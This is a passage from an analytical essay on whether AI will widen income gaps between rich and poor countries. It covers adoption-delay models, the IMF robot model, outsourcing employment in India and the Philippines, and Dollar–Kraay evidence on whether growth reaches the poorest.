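| 7.7% (half of human tasks automated) | 1.33 | 1.77 | 3.1 |
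| 12.1% (three-quarters automated) | 1.66 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all automated) | 2.2 | 4.95 | 24.5 |

Georgieva and Latham-Proença therefore disagree mostly about how much growth will accelerate. If her figure is right, a ten-year delay costs a poor country about 5 per cent of its income, compared with four-fifths if his is right.

With the AI boost, the income ratio between the frontier and a poor country would grow fivefold in 25 years only if both had the same underlying growth rate. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the United States and fell by 0.3 per cent a year in Sub-Saharan Africa. If those trends continued and the AI boost came on top of them, the income ratio between the two would grow more than eightfold. By comparison, the ratio of Britain's income per person to Mali's took two centuries to grow fivefold, from roughly 5 in 1800 to roughly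 25 today.

Poor countries would still become much richer. Latham-Proença starts from an average income of $4,200 a year in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Without AI, he assumes it would grow at 2.5 per cent a year, reaching just under $8,000 after 25 years. With AI, his equations give about $22,000 over the same period with the ten-year delay and about $108,000 without it.

The delay matters more for people near the bottom than these averages suggest. Someone living on $1.95 a day, whose income grows at the average rate for the group, would pass the extreme poverty line of $3.00 in the ninth year with immediate adoption, in the sixteenth with the delay, and in the eighteenth with no AI at all. Late automation would lift this person out of extreme poverty only two years sooner than no AI, because its boost starts after ten years and is small at first. With Sub-Saharan Africa's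 recent growth rate as the baseline, the person would pass the line in the twelfth year with immediate adoption, in the twenty-second with the delay, and never without AI.

### Where the ten years come from

The model also gives a formula for the delay. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a worker. Suppose the cost of machines halves every h years everywhere, and that the cost of machines relative to labour is r times higher in the poor country. Machine costs then have to fall by a further factor of r before automation pays there. That takes log2(r) halvings, so

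D = h × log2(r).

If costs halve every three years and the poor country's disadvantage is tenfold, the delay is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years.

In the robot example, labour costs 32.5 times as much in Seattle as in Lilongwe. If workers in the two cities were equally productive, the robot would become worth buying in Lilongwe about 15 years later than in Seattle. But the wage gap overstates the difference in what the same work costs. Latham-Proença points out that a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's salary but also processes fewer accounts. If the worker in Lilongwe were a third as productive, the delay would shrink to about ten years.

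Latham-Proença cannot estimate the tenfold disadvantage directly, and he uses the formula mainly to check that ten years is plausible. In the formula, expensive finance, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers count as higher machine costs, and low wages count as cheaper labour. The formula omits poor countries' smaller share of cognitive work, because that share affects which tasks make up an economy, not what each task costs.

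### The welfare figures

Latham-Proença's headline estimate is that a ten-year delay would cost the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China about $1.2 quadrillion in income over 25 years, with future income discounted at 4 per cent a year. Current world output is about $110 trillion a year.

He also converts the lost income into an equivalent number of lives. Coefficient Giving values a 1 per cent rise in one person's income for one year at 500 of its own accounting dollars, and saving a life at 3.3 million of them. On these values, the ten-year delay is as bad as losing 1.86 billion lives, and shortening it by one year is worth as much as saving 115 million.

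The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If machines take over only half of the remaining human tasks, the loss falls from the equivalent of 1.86 billion lives to about 690 million. If the transition takes 30 years instead of 15, it falls to about 740 million. If growth under full automation is 30 per cent, the loss rises to about 3.2 billion. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

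The calculation also uses one average income for all 5.4 billion people, so it cannot show how much of the loss would fall on the poorest. It leaves out trade, migration and capital flows, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.

### Objections and replies

Growth may never accelerate as much as Latham-Proença assumes. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, and he accepts that if they are right, his argument is only a thought experiment. He replies that over the past five years, people who expected powerful AI have been right more often than the sceptics. But they were right about what AI could do, which is weaker evidence of how fast firms will build and install machines. He also argues that the lower forecasts allow for regulation and other bottlenecks, while his central case assumes full automation.

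Latham-Proença's case also depends on robots automating physical work. If AI automated office work but not cooking, construction or manufacturing, frontier growth would level off sooner, and poor countries with many young workers could specialise in physical work and sell the results abroad. He concedes that his main point would then matter much less. This is a large concession, because the AI tools people use today mostly do cognitive work.

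The gap might also close by itself. If the boost to growth is temporary, the frontier slows down first, and the poor country grows faster until it has received the same total boost. In the formula, b(s) falls back to zero, and so does the integral. Latham-Proença replies that people would still have lived through years of lower income, and many who are old now would not live to see the gap close. The gap stays at about fivefold if the higher growth rate lasts, and keeps widening if growth keeps accelerating. For it to close while growth stays high, poor countries would have to grow faster than the frontier after the transition. He thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy rather than machines that someone has to buy.

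Some people who expect rapid progress ask why income would matter if AI made electric cars and medicines extremely cheap. Latham-Proença answers that people would still need money to buy them, and that faster adoption would give poor countries more money.

AI may also shorten the delay. For example, a Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers might use AI to fill the gap. Rich countries might also slow themselves down by regulating AI more heavily than poor ones. Latham-Proença considers both effects possible but too weak to overcome the four obstacles, partly because competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages strict rules.

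His own formula supports this objection more strongly than his reply suggests. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, a tenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of just over three years, and the final gap would be 1.7-fold instead of fivefold. The technical note acknowledges that whatever speeds up automation at the frontier also tends to shorten the delay, so a very fast transition is hard to reconcile with a very long lag. Faster cost declines would help less if poor countries lacked power or skills altogether, or if manufacturers sold their limited supply of machines to high-wage countries first.

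Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, thinks the model is too optimistic. He argues that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity, and that AI could make catching up harder by automating the low-wage work that earlier latecomers used to build up capital. Latham-Proença agrees that it is probably too optimistic to assume poor countries will follow the same path after a fixed delay, and says he kept the assumption for simplicity. If a poor country instead stopped at half automation and grew at 7.7 per cent a year while the frontier grew at 18 per cent, the ratio between their incomes would double about every seven years.

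## The case that AI will close the route out of poverty and pay its owners

AI could also make some poor countries poorer in absolute terms. Most countries that caught up with the rich world in the past half-century did so by selling it goods made with cheap labour, and AI may make cheap labour worth less. The income that used to go to workers would then go to the owners of machines, few of whom live in poor countries. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent, so aid is unlikely to replace the lost trade.

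### What happens when labour loses value

Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to specialise in growing rice, which it did best at the time, but the government chose industry instead. Factories making simple goods for export gave South Korea and its neighbours jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and the knowledge to move on to more complex products. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that growth led only by such exports will no longer be possible. They expect AI to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which are what most poor countries sell. They also expect a few firms in a few countries to dominate AI markets. INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* explains that a slightly better AI producer can serve everyone, whereas a village cobbler who is slightly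 better than a rival can mend only so many shoes.

Their basic model has two inputs, capital K and labour L, which produce world output

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α).

Capital receives a share α of all income and labour receives the rest. The poor country has only labour, so its income is the number of its workers times the wage, (1 − α)Y/L. An innovation that lets capital take over some of labour's tasks raises α. Output then rises, which pushes the wage up, but labour's share shrinks, which pushes it down. Let k stand for K/L, in units chosen so that firms find the innovation worth using once k is above 1. The wage falls if

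1 < k < e^(1/(1 − α)).

With α at one-third, the upper limit on k is about 4.5. Suppose k is 2 and the innovation raises α from one-third to 0.4. World output rises by about 5 per cent, but the wage and the poor country's income both fall by about 6 per cent. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles and buys food with the proceeds. If its people already live near subsistence, such a fall could leave them hungry.

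The result may be different in the long run, because more productive capital encourages people to accumulate more of it, which raises the demand for workers. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and the return on capital settles back to its old level, workers end up better off than before. But workers can still lose permanently if another input, such as land, is scarce. Landowners could then take all the gains from automation and some of what workers used to earn.

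A government can tax the winners from a new technology to compensate the losers, but not if the winners are abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think that AI could leave whole nations worse off even though the world has enough to compensate everyone. They stress how uncertain this risk is, and think China may have moved far enough beyond cheap labour to be among the winners.

### The IMF model of robots and wages

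In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, IMF economists Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) build a model in which rich and poor countries get better machines at the same time, yet the income gap between them still widens. In Latham-Proença's model, the gap comes from late adoption instead. The IMF model has two regions that produce the same good from labour, ordinary capital and "robots", its term for AI and automation in general. The advanced region gets more output from the same inputs, and its income per person is 15 times higher, like that of the United States relative to low-income countries. Workers cannot move between regions, but money can. The economists model the AI revolution as a doubling of robots' productivity in both regions.

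The result depends on how easily robots replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more readily firms switch from one to the other when relative costs change. In the model,

robots per worker (advanced) / robots per worker (developing) = (wage ratio)^σ.

If wages are ten times higher in the advanced region, its firms use ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. When σ is 1, robots account for the same share of income in both regions, and both gain equally when robots improve. When σ is 3, the developing region has hardly any robots, so the same improvement raises income per person there by much less than in the advanced region, where it rises by about 39 per cent in the long run.

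Capital outflows make the early years worse for the developing region. Better robots are most profitable where wages are high, so the region's savers lend abroad instead of investing at home. With σ at 3, the region's output falls for a time, and its wages take longer to recover than those in the advanced region. The savers eventually earn enough interest for the region to consume more than it produces. Blocking capital flows would prevent most of the early losses but also most of this later gain. The poorest households have little to lend, so they would suffer the fall in wages and receive little of the interest.

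In the versions of the model described so far, the developing region still gains in the long run. It can lose permanently in a version with two kinds of worker and two goods, where robots replace only unskilled workers. In that version, 30 per cent of workers are skilled in the advanced region and 2 per cent in the developing region, so the developing region specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots make that good cheaper, so the developing region earns less for its exports. If σ is high enough, its income falls below where it started.

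These results depend on σ being well above 1, and the evidence for that is thin. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 1 per cent higher manufacturing wages had about 1.65 per cent more industrial robots per worker. Alonso and colleagues take this and a similar pattern over time as rough signs that σ is between 1.5 and 3. But high-wage countries differ from low-wage ones in many other ways, and a correlation for factory robots is weak evidence about software that answers customers' questions.

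More recent work at the IMF also predicts divergence, but for a reason closer to Latham-Proença's. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI earlier and benefit immediately. They describe the resulting gap as temporary but potentially long-lasting.

### Garments and light manufacturing

Robots have not yet made cheap factory labour obsolete. VoxDev's *The development economics of AI* (2026) notes that AI's effect on manufacturing still depends on cheaper and better robots. Low wages could also protect exporters for years. In Latham-Proença's example, a robot in a Seattle factory costs 25 times as much as a garment worker in Lilongwe. The robot's cost would have to fall 25-fold to undercut the worker's, or about eightfold if the worker is a third as productive as the robot. He assumes that robot costs halve every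 three years, so this would take between 9 and 14 years. The calculation leaves out shipping costs, which favour factories near their customers, and assumes that the robot can sew.

After that point, low wages would no longer protect exports. An employer in Lilongwe might still have no reason to buy a robot, but foreign customers could buy shirts from an automated factory elsewhere.

That factory might well be in China. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016, mostly because of China, according to Alonso and colleagues. They expect Africa to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030, and policymakers had hoped that simple factory work would move there as Chinese wages rose. If Chinese factories automate that work instead, the jobs might never reach Africa. This matters more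 for the poorest people than what happens to existing factory workers, because most of the extreme poor live in countries that have not yet industrialised.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell extends the argument to the extreme case where machines could do all work. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers much more productive, and in that case they would lose this source of growth.

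Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, is more hopeful about growth itself. He thinks poor countries could grow by importing machines that contain AI, such as self-driving tractors, and that this could be faster than educating a workforce. They would still have to borrow the money for the machines or raise it from their own citizens.

### Call centres and online freelance work

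AI can already do much of the work that India and the Philippines export by phone and internet. Whether that reduces employment depends on demand. A 2025 study, reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), found that AI assistance helped support workers solve 15 per cent more customer problems per hour, and that less experienced workers gained most. If the number of calls stayed the same, a firm would need 13 per cent fewer workers. It would keep them all only if lower prices or better service brought in 15 per cent more work.

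In the Philippines, demand has so far grown fast enough for employment to rise. The outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 3.7 per cent more than the year before, and contact centres alone added about 60,000 workers. But the industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in the Straits Times, thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic goal, which would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Proposals in the United States to keep call centres there could also reduce hiring in the Philippines.

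Revenue may grow faster than employment. The Philippine outsourcing industry expects revenue to rise from $40 billion in 2025 to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in 2028 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). In the best case for both, revenue would rise by 26 per cent and employment by 13 per cent. The industry's leaders used to aim mainly for more workers but now emphasise AI skills and more valuable services (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*).

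India shows clearer signs of weaker hiring. According to a World Bank panel summary, generative AI reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by around 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations where it could most easily replace people. Entry-level and upper-middle-skilled workers lost the most. The Bank has since found slower hiring at multinationals' local offices and at firms that supply global companies, according to Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. Clients also increasingly pay Indian firms for results rather than for the number of people on a project, so a firm can win more work without hiring more graduates.

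ICRIER's *AI and Jobs*, a survey of 651 Indian IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026, found no large-scale job losses and only a modest slowdown in hiring, mainly at entry level. Demand grew fastest in the technical and analytical occupations most exposed to AI. OpenAI supported the study, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *India’s IT Industry Adopts Generative AI While Avoiding Large-Scale Job Losses*. The survey's findings conflict less with the World Bank's than they seem to, because the Bank's 20 per cent applies to jobs in which AI can replace a worker, while workers in many exposed IT jobs use AI as a tool.

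Company records weakly support the same conclusion. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* follows 13 listed Indian IT firms from 2010 to 2025 and links greater exposure to generative AI with weaker hiring. The effect is statistically significant only in the subsample with better data, and an earlier wave of AI around 2016 had no such effect.

Freelancers who sell small jobs online have less protection. Umar Saif told VoxDev that he expects AI to displace copyediting, logo design and basic coding fairly quickly. Figures on AI use would miss much of this, because they don't record the contracts clients didn't renew or the people they didn't hire.

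So far, AI has made these industries harder to enter without shrinking them. Few of their workers were ever in extreme poverty, since the jobs usually require a good education and fluent English. The loss is greater for countries that hoped to copy India, though opinions differ on how much they would lose. Tadepalli considers growth based on exported services "dead", but thinks the strategy was overrated and that other countries might never have managed to follow India and the Philippines.

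### Why wages could converge

A 2026 exercise in trade theory reaches the opposite prediction about wages. It uses the Heckscher–Ohlin model, in which countries export goods that rely heavily on the inputs they have in abundance. Bangladesh has many workers without much schooling and exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers and exports microchips. If trade is free and countries use the same technology, workers with the same skills earn the same in every country. The "North" is then richer than the "South" only because more of its workers are skilled.

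The exercise assumes that AI replaces skilled workers but not unskilled ones, because AI so far does more with documents than with physical objects. Skilled wages fall because skilled labour is no longer scarce, and unskilled wages rise because unskilled labour is now relatively scarcer. Because the North has most of the skilled workers, average wages in the two regions move closer together.

A hypothetical world of 100 people shows each step. The North has 20 people, 12 of them skilled, and the South has 80, 8 of them skilled. Half of world income goes to skilled work and half to unskilled work, so skilled workers earn $40 a day and unskilled workers $10. Then AI that costs nothing to run does the work of 60 more skilled people. World output doubles, and everyone's wage becomes $20 a day. The AI's owners receive $1,200 a day, and the exercise assumes that 80 per cent of this goes to the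 North.

| | Average income before | Wage after | AI income per person | Average income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $28 | $20 | $48 | $68 |
| South | $13 | $20 | $3 | $23 |

Wages are now equal, but the income ratio between North and South has risen from 2.2 to 3.0. The gap comes from AI rents, the income that goes to the owners of AI models, chips and data centres beyond what it took to supply them. The South still gains in absolute terms. Unskilled workers' wages double everywhere, but skilled workers' wages halve, including those of the South's few graduates.

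In the exercise, the South would need to own about two-thirds of AI rents to stop the income gap from growing. The share is so high because the South has most of the world's people, so its rents are divided among more of them. It currently owns only a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital.

The two-thirds threshold depends heavily on how unequal the world is at the start. In the hypothetical world above, the threshold is 40 per cent. More generally, if wages converge, the South keeps pace whenever its share of AI rents is at least as large as its original share of world income. A two-thirds threshold would mean that the South started with more than two-thirds of world income. Low- and middle-income countries outside China actually have about a fifth of world output, by Latham-Proença's figures, so their threshold would be a fifth or less. That is still several times what they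 own, so the warning about ownership holds, but two-thirds should not serve as a target.

Other assumptions in the model also favour convergence. Differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap between countries, and wages for the same work differ widely between them. A farmer whose crop never leaves the district may not benefit when the world price of unskilled labour rises. The model also leaves out how countries acquire skills and industries over time, which is Korinek and Stiglitz's main concern.

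### Which work AI replaces and who collects the rents

The models predict different effects on wages mainly because they assume that AI replaces different kinds of workers. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that if robots replaced skilled workers, the price effect in their model would reverse and the developing region's exports would become more valuable. At present, AI does far more office work than sewing or harvesting, which fits the trade exercise better. India and the Philippines are partial exceptions, because they export the kind of work AI can do. Poor countries could therefore benefit at first from higher relative wages for physical work, then lose that advantage when robots improve. If AI mostly makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, the advantage never appears, because the North has more skilled workers for AI to assist.

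The effect on incomes also depends on how much AI's owners can charge. If AI services are in unlimited supply and many firms compete to sell them, their price falls towards the cost of providing them, which is mostly electricity. Owners then lose their rents, and users gain through lower prices. The exercise includes this caveat but assumes that owners will keep their rents. The evidence is mixed. Models as capable as the first ChatGPT are now almost free to use, but owners may still earn large rents from the newest models and from chips, where fewer firms compete.

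Hosting a data centre would not give a poor country much of those rents. The centre's foreign owners would pay for land and electricity, and these payments would hardly rise as AI became more valuable. To collect rents, the country would need to own part of the supply chain, for example by holding shares in the firms that make chips or models.

Even then, the rents would not automatically reach its poorest people. Tadepalli points out that when poor countries grew through textiles and similar industries, workers earned most of the new income, so redistribution came "for free". If growth came from machines, governments would have to collect the income and pass it on. He worries that some governments would have less reason to do so, because they would have less to lose by neglecting people whose labour they no longer needed.

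## Whether growth within a country reaches its poorest people

Forecasts of what AI will do for the poorest depend on how their incomes change when their country's average income rises. Surveys covering several decades of growth show fairly clearly that the incomes of the poorest fifth of the population have, on average, risen by the same percentage as everyone else's. But many countries have departed from that average, and the evidence is weaker for the very poorest people.

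### The one-for-one average

Dollar and Kraay (2002), in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, defined the poor as the poorest fifth of each country's population. They collected surveys from 92 countries over four decades and compared incomes at least five years apart, which gave them 285 periods. They then estimated b in the equation

ln(y_poor) = a + b × ln(y_mean),

where b is the percentage change in the income of the poorest fifth that goes with a 1 per cent change in average income. Their preferred estimate was 1.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

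The average income of the poorest fifth equals the national average times their share of all income, divided by 0.2. A value of 1 for b therefore means their share did not systematically rise or fall as countries grew richer. Dollar and Kraay found no significant change in this pattern between the 1960s and the 1990s, or between periods of growth and decline. In Indonesia, for example, the share of the poorest fifth rose slightly during the Asian financial crisis, from 8 per cent in 1996 to 9 per cent in 1999. The same percentage loss can still do more harm to a poor household, which has less to fall back on.

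Dollar and Kraay measured average income by GDP per person, but household incomes in surveys often grow more slowly than GDP. In *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor*, Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2013) took average incomes from the surveys instead. Across 299 periods in 117 countries, they estimated b at 1.06 for the poorest fifth and 1.00 for the poorest 40 per cent. The 2016 journal version covers 121 countries and reaches the same conclusion. If survey incomes grow at three-quarters of the rate of GDP, which Ravallion takes to be typical, 1 per cent GDP growth raises the incomes of the poorest fifth by about 0.75 per cent.

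### How far countries depart from the average

The income of the poorest 40 per cent grows at the rate of average income plus the rate at which their share of income grows. In the 299 periods, average income grew by 1.4 per cent a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the periods differed) of 4.7 percentage points. The share of the poorest 40 per cent did not change on average, but its growth rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Because the two growth rates are almost unrelated, their squared standard deviations add up, and growth in average income accounts for

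4.7² / (4.7² + 2.5²) = 0.78

of the variation in how fast the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent grew. Dollar and colleagues put the figure at 77 per cent, and at 62 per cent for the poorest fifth.

A spread of 2.5 points allows many exceptions when growth averages only 1.4 per cent. If changes in the share follow a bell curve, the poorest 40 per cent would lose income in nearly three out of ten periods when average income grew at 1.4 per cent a year, but in only about one in forty when it grew at 5 per cent. Survey errors exaggerate the spread, so real losses are probably rarer, but slow growth can still easily leave the poor no better off.

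The incomes of the poor can grow quickly even while their share of total income falls. In East Asia, periods of faster growth tended to reduce that share, yet the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent grew by 3.2 per cent a year, more than in any other region. In Latin America in the 2000s, the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent grew more slowly, by 2.3 per cent a year, but average income grew by only 1.2 per cent, so their share rose.

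These averages also give every country equal weight, so China has no more influence on them than Uruguay. Dollar pointed out in Brookings' *Growth and Income of the Poor* that the share of the poorest fifth rose very slightly across 118 countries in the 2000s. That is reassuring about the typical country, but the world's poorest people are concentrated in a few countries that may not be typical.

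Even when the incomes of the poor grow at the same rate as everyone else's, the poor receive few of the extra dollars. Indonesia's poorest fifth had 8 per cent of all income in 1996, so with equal growth rates it would have received 8 cents of each extra dollar.

### Whether growth is the cause

The one-for-one pattern does not prove that growth raised the incomes of the poor. Inequality may also affect growth, though studies disagree about whether it speeds or slows it. Dollar and Kraay tried to rule out this reverse effect by using earlier growth and earlier income levels to predict average income, since later changes in the poor's share of income could not have caused them. Their estimate was 1.19 when they compared income levels and 0.91 when they compared changes within countries, neither significantly different from 1. The comparison of levels would still mislead if some lasting feature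 of a country, such as who owns its land, affected both its growth and the poor's share of income.

Oxfam raised a more practical objection in *Growth with equity is good for the poor* (2000), its reply to an early draft of Dollar and Kraay's paper. It argued that policymakers need to know which types of growth improve the distribution of income. Policymakers have learned little about this from cross-country data. Dollar and Kraay found little sign that trade, the rule of law, primary schooling or social spending systematically changed the poorest fifth's share of income.

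Dollar and colleagues later tested 17 such variables in all 131,072 possible combinations. Faster growth in agriculture went with a rising share for the poorest fifth in 29 per cent of the combinations that included it, which makes sense because so many poor people farm. But adding agriculture or any other variable did little to improve the predictions. Dollar and colleagues call their main findings, in a sense, "non-results", because they show only that growth has been neutral on average. Errors in the surveys could also hide real effects. The past average would be an unreliable guide to AI-driven growth if that growth relied less on the work of poor people than past growth did.

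### People at the bottom of the poorest fifth

Even the poorest fifth is a broad group, so its average income can rise while its poorest members gain nothing. James Foster and Miguel Székely tested for this with a "general mean", a kind of average that gives more weight to low incomes. One example is the harmonic mean, the number of people divided by the sum of 1/income. In the five-person country from the worked example, ordinary mean income rose by 25 per cent, from $8 to $10. The harmonic mean rose by only 12 per cent, from $2.61 to $2.92, because it depends mostly on the two poorest people, who gained 10 per cent each.

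*¿Es el crecimiento económico bueno para los pobres?* (Foster and Székely, 2001) applied this method to 144 surveys from 20 countries. It found that the average weighted towards low incomes rose with average income, but considerably less than one for one. The journal version, *Is Economic Growth Good for the Poor?* (Foster and Székely, 2008), found that the weighted average's response to growth was not significantly different from zero.

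According to Dollar and Kraay, Kraay and Ravallion replied that survey errors probably caused the result. An average that depends mostly on the lowest incomes is very sensitive to mistakes in recording them. If an interviewer in the five-person country wrote down $0.10 for the poorest person instead of $1.10, the harmonic mean would appear to fall by 82 per cent instead of rising by 12. One mistake matters far less among thousands of households, but surveys contain many mistakes.

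Foster and Székely's results conflict with Dollar and Kraay's less than they seem to. In a mainly Latin American sample, Foster and Székely also found that the ordinary average income of the poorest fifth rose about one for one with overall average income. The results differ for the poorest people within that fifth, whose incomes surveys measure worst.

### China, India and Sub-Saharan Africa

The World Bank drew growth incidence curves for whole regions in 2026. They show that incomes grew at nearly every rank of the income distribution in all six developing regions between 2000 and 2019. In East Asia and the Pacific, incomes grew by more than 6 per cent a year across most of the distribution. In Sub-Saharan Africa, poorer households' incomes grew faster than richer households', but growth was modest at every level.

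The curves for 2019 to 2025 are much worse. Income growth among the poorest was close to zero in Sub-Saharan Africa, and consumption among the poorest fell in the region that combines the Middle East and North Africa with Afghanistan and Pakistan. In South Asia, poorer households still did relatively well. The recent curves are less reliable because where the Bank has no new survey, it has to assume how national growth reached the poor.

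China's economy grew so fast that poverty fell and even the poorest people gained, although inequality rose. India started out more equal than Ghana or Uganda. Besley and Cord (2007), in *Delivering on the Promise of Pro-Poor Growth*, put its Gini coefficient at 0.28 in the early 1990s, compared with 0.37 in Ghana and 0.36 in Uganda. Yet the poverty rate in all three countries fell by just under 4 per cent a year in the 1990s and early 2000s.

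Ghana and Uganda show that growth in Africa can reduce poverty quickly, at least for a time. But most workers there stayed in farming or poorly paid self-employment, and the benefits of economic reform seem to have been short-lived. Across the eight countries in the book, the poverty rate fell by about 1.08 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in GDP per person. The editors chose the countries because they had been relatively successful, so this figure may not hold elsewhere.

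Ravallion estimates that the growth elasticity of poverty, the percentage change in the poverty rate for each 1 per cent of growth, is −3.2 in India and −1.6 in Nigeria. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because the same fall in percentage points is a smaller share of a higher poverty rate. The estimates can therefore overstate how much less growth does for the Nigerian poor. The table shows how 1 per cent of growth would affect poverty in four hypothetical countries if everyone's income grew at the same rate and the logarithm of income followed a bell curve.

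| Starting poverty rate | Gini coefficient | Elasticity | Fall in poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | −3.2 | 0.32 points |
| 10% | 0.4 | −2.4 | 0.24 points |
| 45% | 0.3 | −1.6 | 0.73 points |
| 45% | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.53 points |

At either level of inequality, the elasticity is half as large in the poorer country, but growth lifts more than twice as many people per hundred out of poverty. Close to half of Sub-Saharan Africa's population is extremely poor, so a low elasticity there doesn't show that growth bypasses the poor. Higher inequality, however, makes growth less effective at reducing poverty. More than a third of the world's extreme poor now live in countries with a Gini above 0.4, according to the World Bank. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026) reports that this share has almost doubled in 25 years.

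Africa's larger problem has been a lack of growth. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that populations are growing at nearly 2.5 per cent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor. If the poverty rate falls by 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income per person (an elasticity of −1.2), income per person would have to grow by about 2.1 per cent a year just to keep the number of poor people from rising. In Sub-Saharan Africa, income per person has recently been falling.

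Mahler links this failure to conflict, poor economic management and corruption. Of the 43 countries not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050, 33 have at least one of these problems. The overlap does not show which is the cause, since poverty can also contribute to conflict and weak government.

### The stall since 2013

According to the World Bank, 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor today if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace. The countries that had reduced poverty fastest had few extremely poor people left, and many of the countries that were still poor stopped making progress. Between 1980 and 2019, at least 85 per cent of the world's poor lived in countries where poverty had fallen over the previous decade. Mahler finds that more than half now live in countries where it has risen, including Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan.

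If growth continues at the past decade's rates, the World Bank expects both the number and the share of people in extreme poverty to be higher in 2030 than today. Mahler projects that if countries continue on their current paths, the global extreme poverty rate will rise from around 10 per cent to around 15 per cent by 2050, adding more than 600 million people. If every country instead reduced poverty as fast as South Korea once did, the rate would fall to 1.2 per cent, according to the World Bank.

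The number of poor people could rise even if poverty rates fell everywhere, because populations are growing fastest in the poorest countries. For example, a country of 100 million people whose population grows by 2.5 per cent a year would have 185 million people after 25 years. If its poverty rate fell from 50 to 30 per cent over that time, the number of poor people would still rise from 50 million to 56 million.

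These projections extend past trends without any added growth from AI, so they are a useful baseline. To reduce the number of extremely poor people, AI would first have to offset the increase that is already likely.

### Did the extreme poor gain only 10 per cent?

The World Bank finds that consumption since 1990 has risen about 70 per cent for the world and about 10 per cent for the extreme poor. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dollar and Kraay, who look at a fixed fraction of each country's population, while the Bank's figure for the extreme poor covers whoever is below $3.00 a day at the time.

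Because of this selection effect, the Bank's average can fall while poor people gain. If one poor person goes from $1 to $1.10 a day and another from $2 to $3.20, the second is no longer counted as poor, so the average among those still poor falls from $1.50 to $1.10. The Bank's average also could not have kept up with the world's. It started at $1.80 and only includes people below the $3.00 line, so it could not have risen by more than 67 per cent.

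Comparing the same fraction of humanity in both years gives a very different result. In 1990 about 43 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor. Today the poorest 10 per cent average $1.95 a day, and the next 33 per cent all live on at least $3.00. The poorest 43 per cent therefore average at least

(10 × $1.95 + 33 × $3.00) / 43 = $2.76,

which is 53 per cent more than in 1990. This is a minimum. If the 33 per cent above the line averaged just $3.40, the whole group would have matched the world's 70 per cent, and their incomes actually run from $3.00 to about $8. The poorest 43 per cent have therefore almost certainly gained faster than the world average. Much of this was due to growth in China and India, so it says little about how growth was shared within each country.

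Some of the Bank's warning still holds. The people who remain extremely poor are hardly better off than the extreme poor of 1990. According to the World Bank, their average consumption has fallen over the past decade. People leaving the group explain less of that fall, because progress against poverty had slowed so much. The gap between the average person and the extreme poor has grown from $11 to $20 a day. Most of that increase would have happened even if both had grown at the same rate, since growth of 70 per cent for each would have widened the gap to about $19.

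### The consumption floor

Ravallion (2016), in *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, sets out how he estimates the consumption floor, the lowest standard of living that anyone has to endure for long. He could not simply take the lowest figure in each survey, because that household might have had an unusually bad week or reported its spending wrongly. His weighted average instead covers everyone below a cut-off z, with weights proportional to how far below it they are. This works out as

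floor = z × (1 − SPG/PG).

PG is the average shortfall, measured as a fraction of the cut-off, and SPG is the average of the squares of those fractions. Both count people above the cut-off as zero. If two poor people live on $1 and $2 and the cut-off is $3, their shortfalls are $2 and $1. The weights are therefore two-thirds and one-third, and the estimated floor is $1.33.

Ravallion set the cut-off at $1.25 a day in 2005 prices, the extreme poverty line at the time. The floor for the developing world rose from $0.59 in 1981 to $0.68 in 2011, while average consumption rose from $2.70 to $5.23. A separate estimate of the cost of bare survival was $0.67. However, the number of people living near the floor, on less than $0.87 a day, fell from 1.3 billion to 423 million over the period.

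The same selection effect can distort this estimate. If the two people's incomes rise from $1 and $2 to $1.10 and $3.20, the estimated floor falls from $1.33 to $1.10, even though the poorest person has gained. When Ravallion used the poorest 20 per cent in each year instead of a fixed cut-off, the floor almost doubled, from $0.37 to about $0.68. He prefers the fixed cut-off because he thinks a poorer society could have a larger share of people living at the floor.

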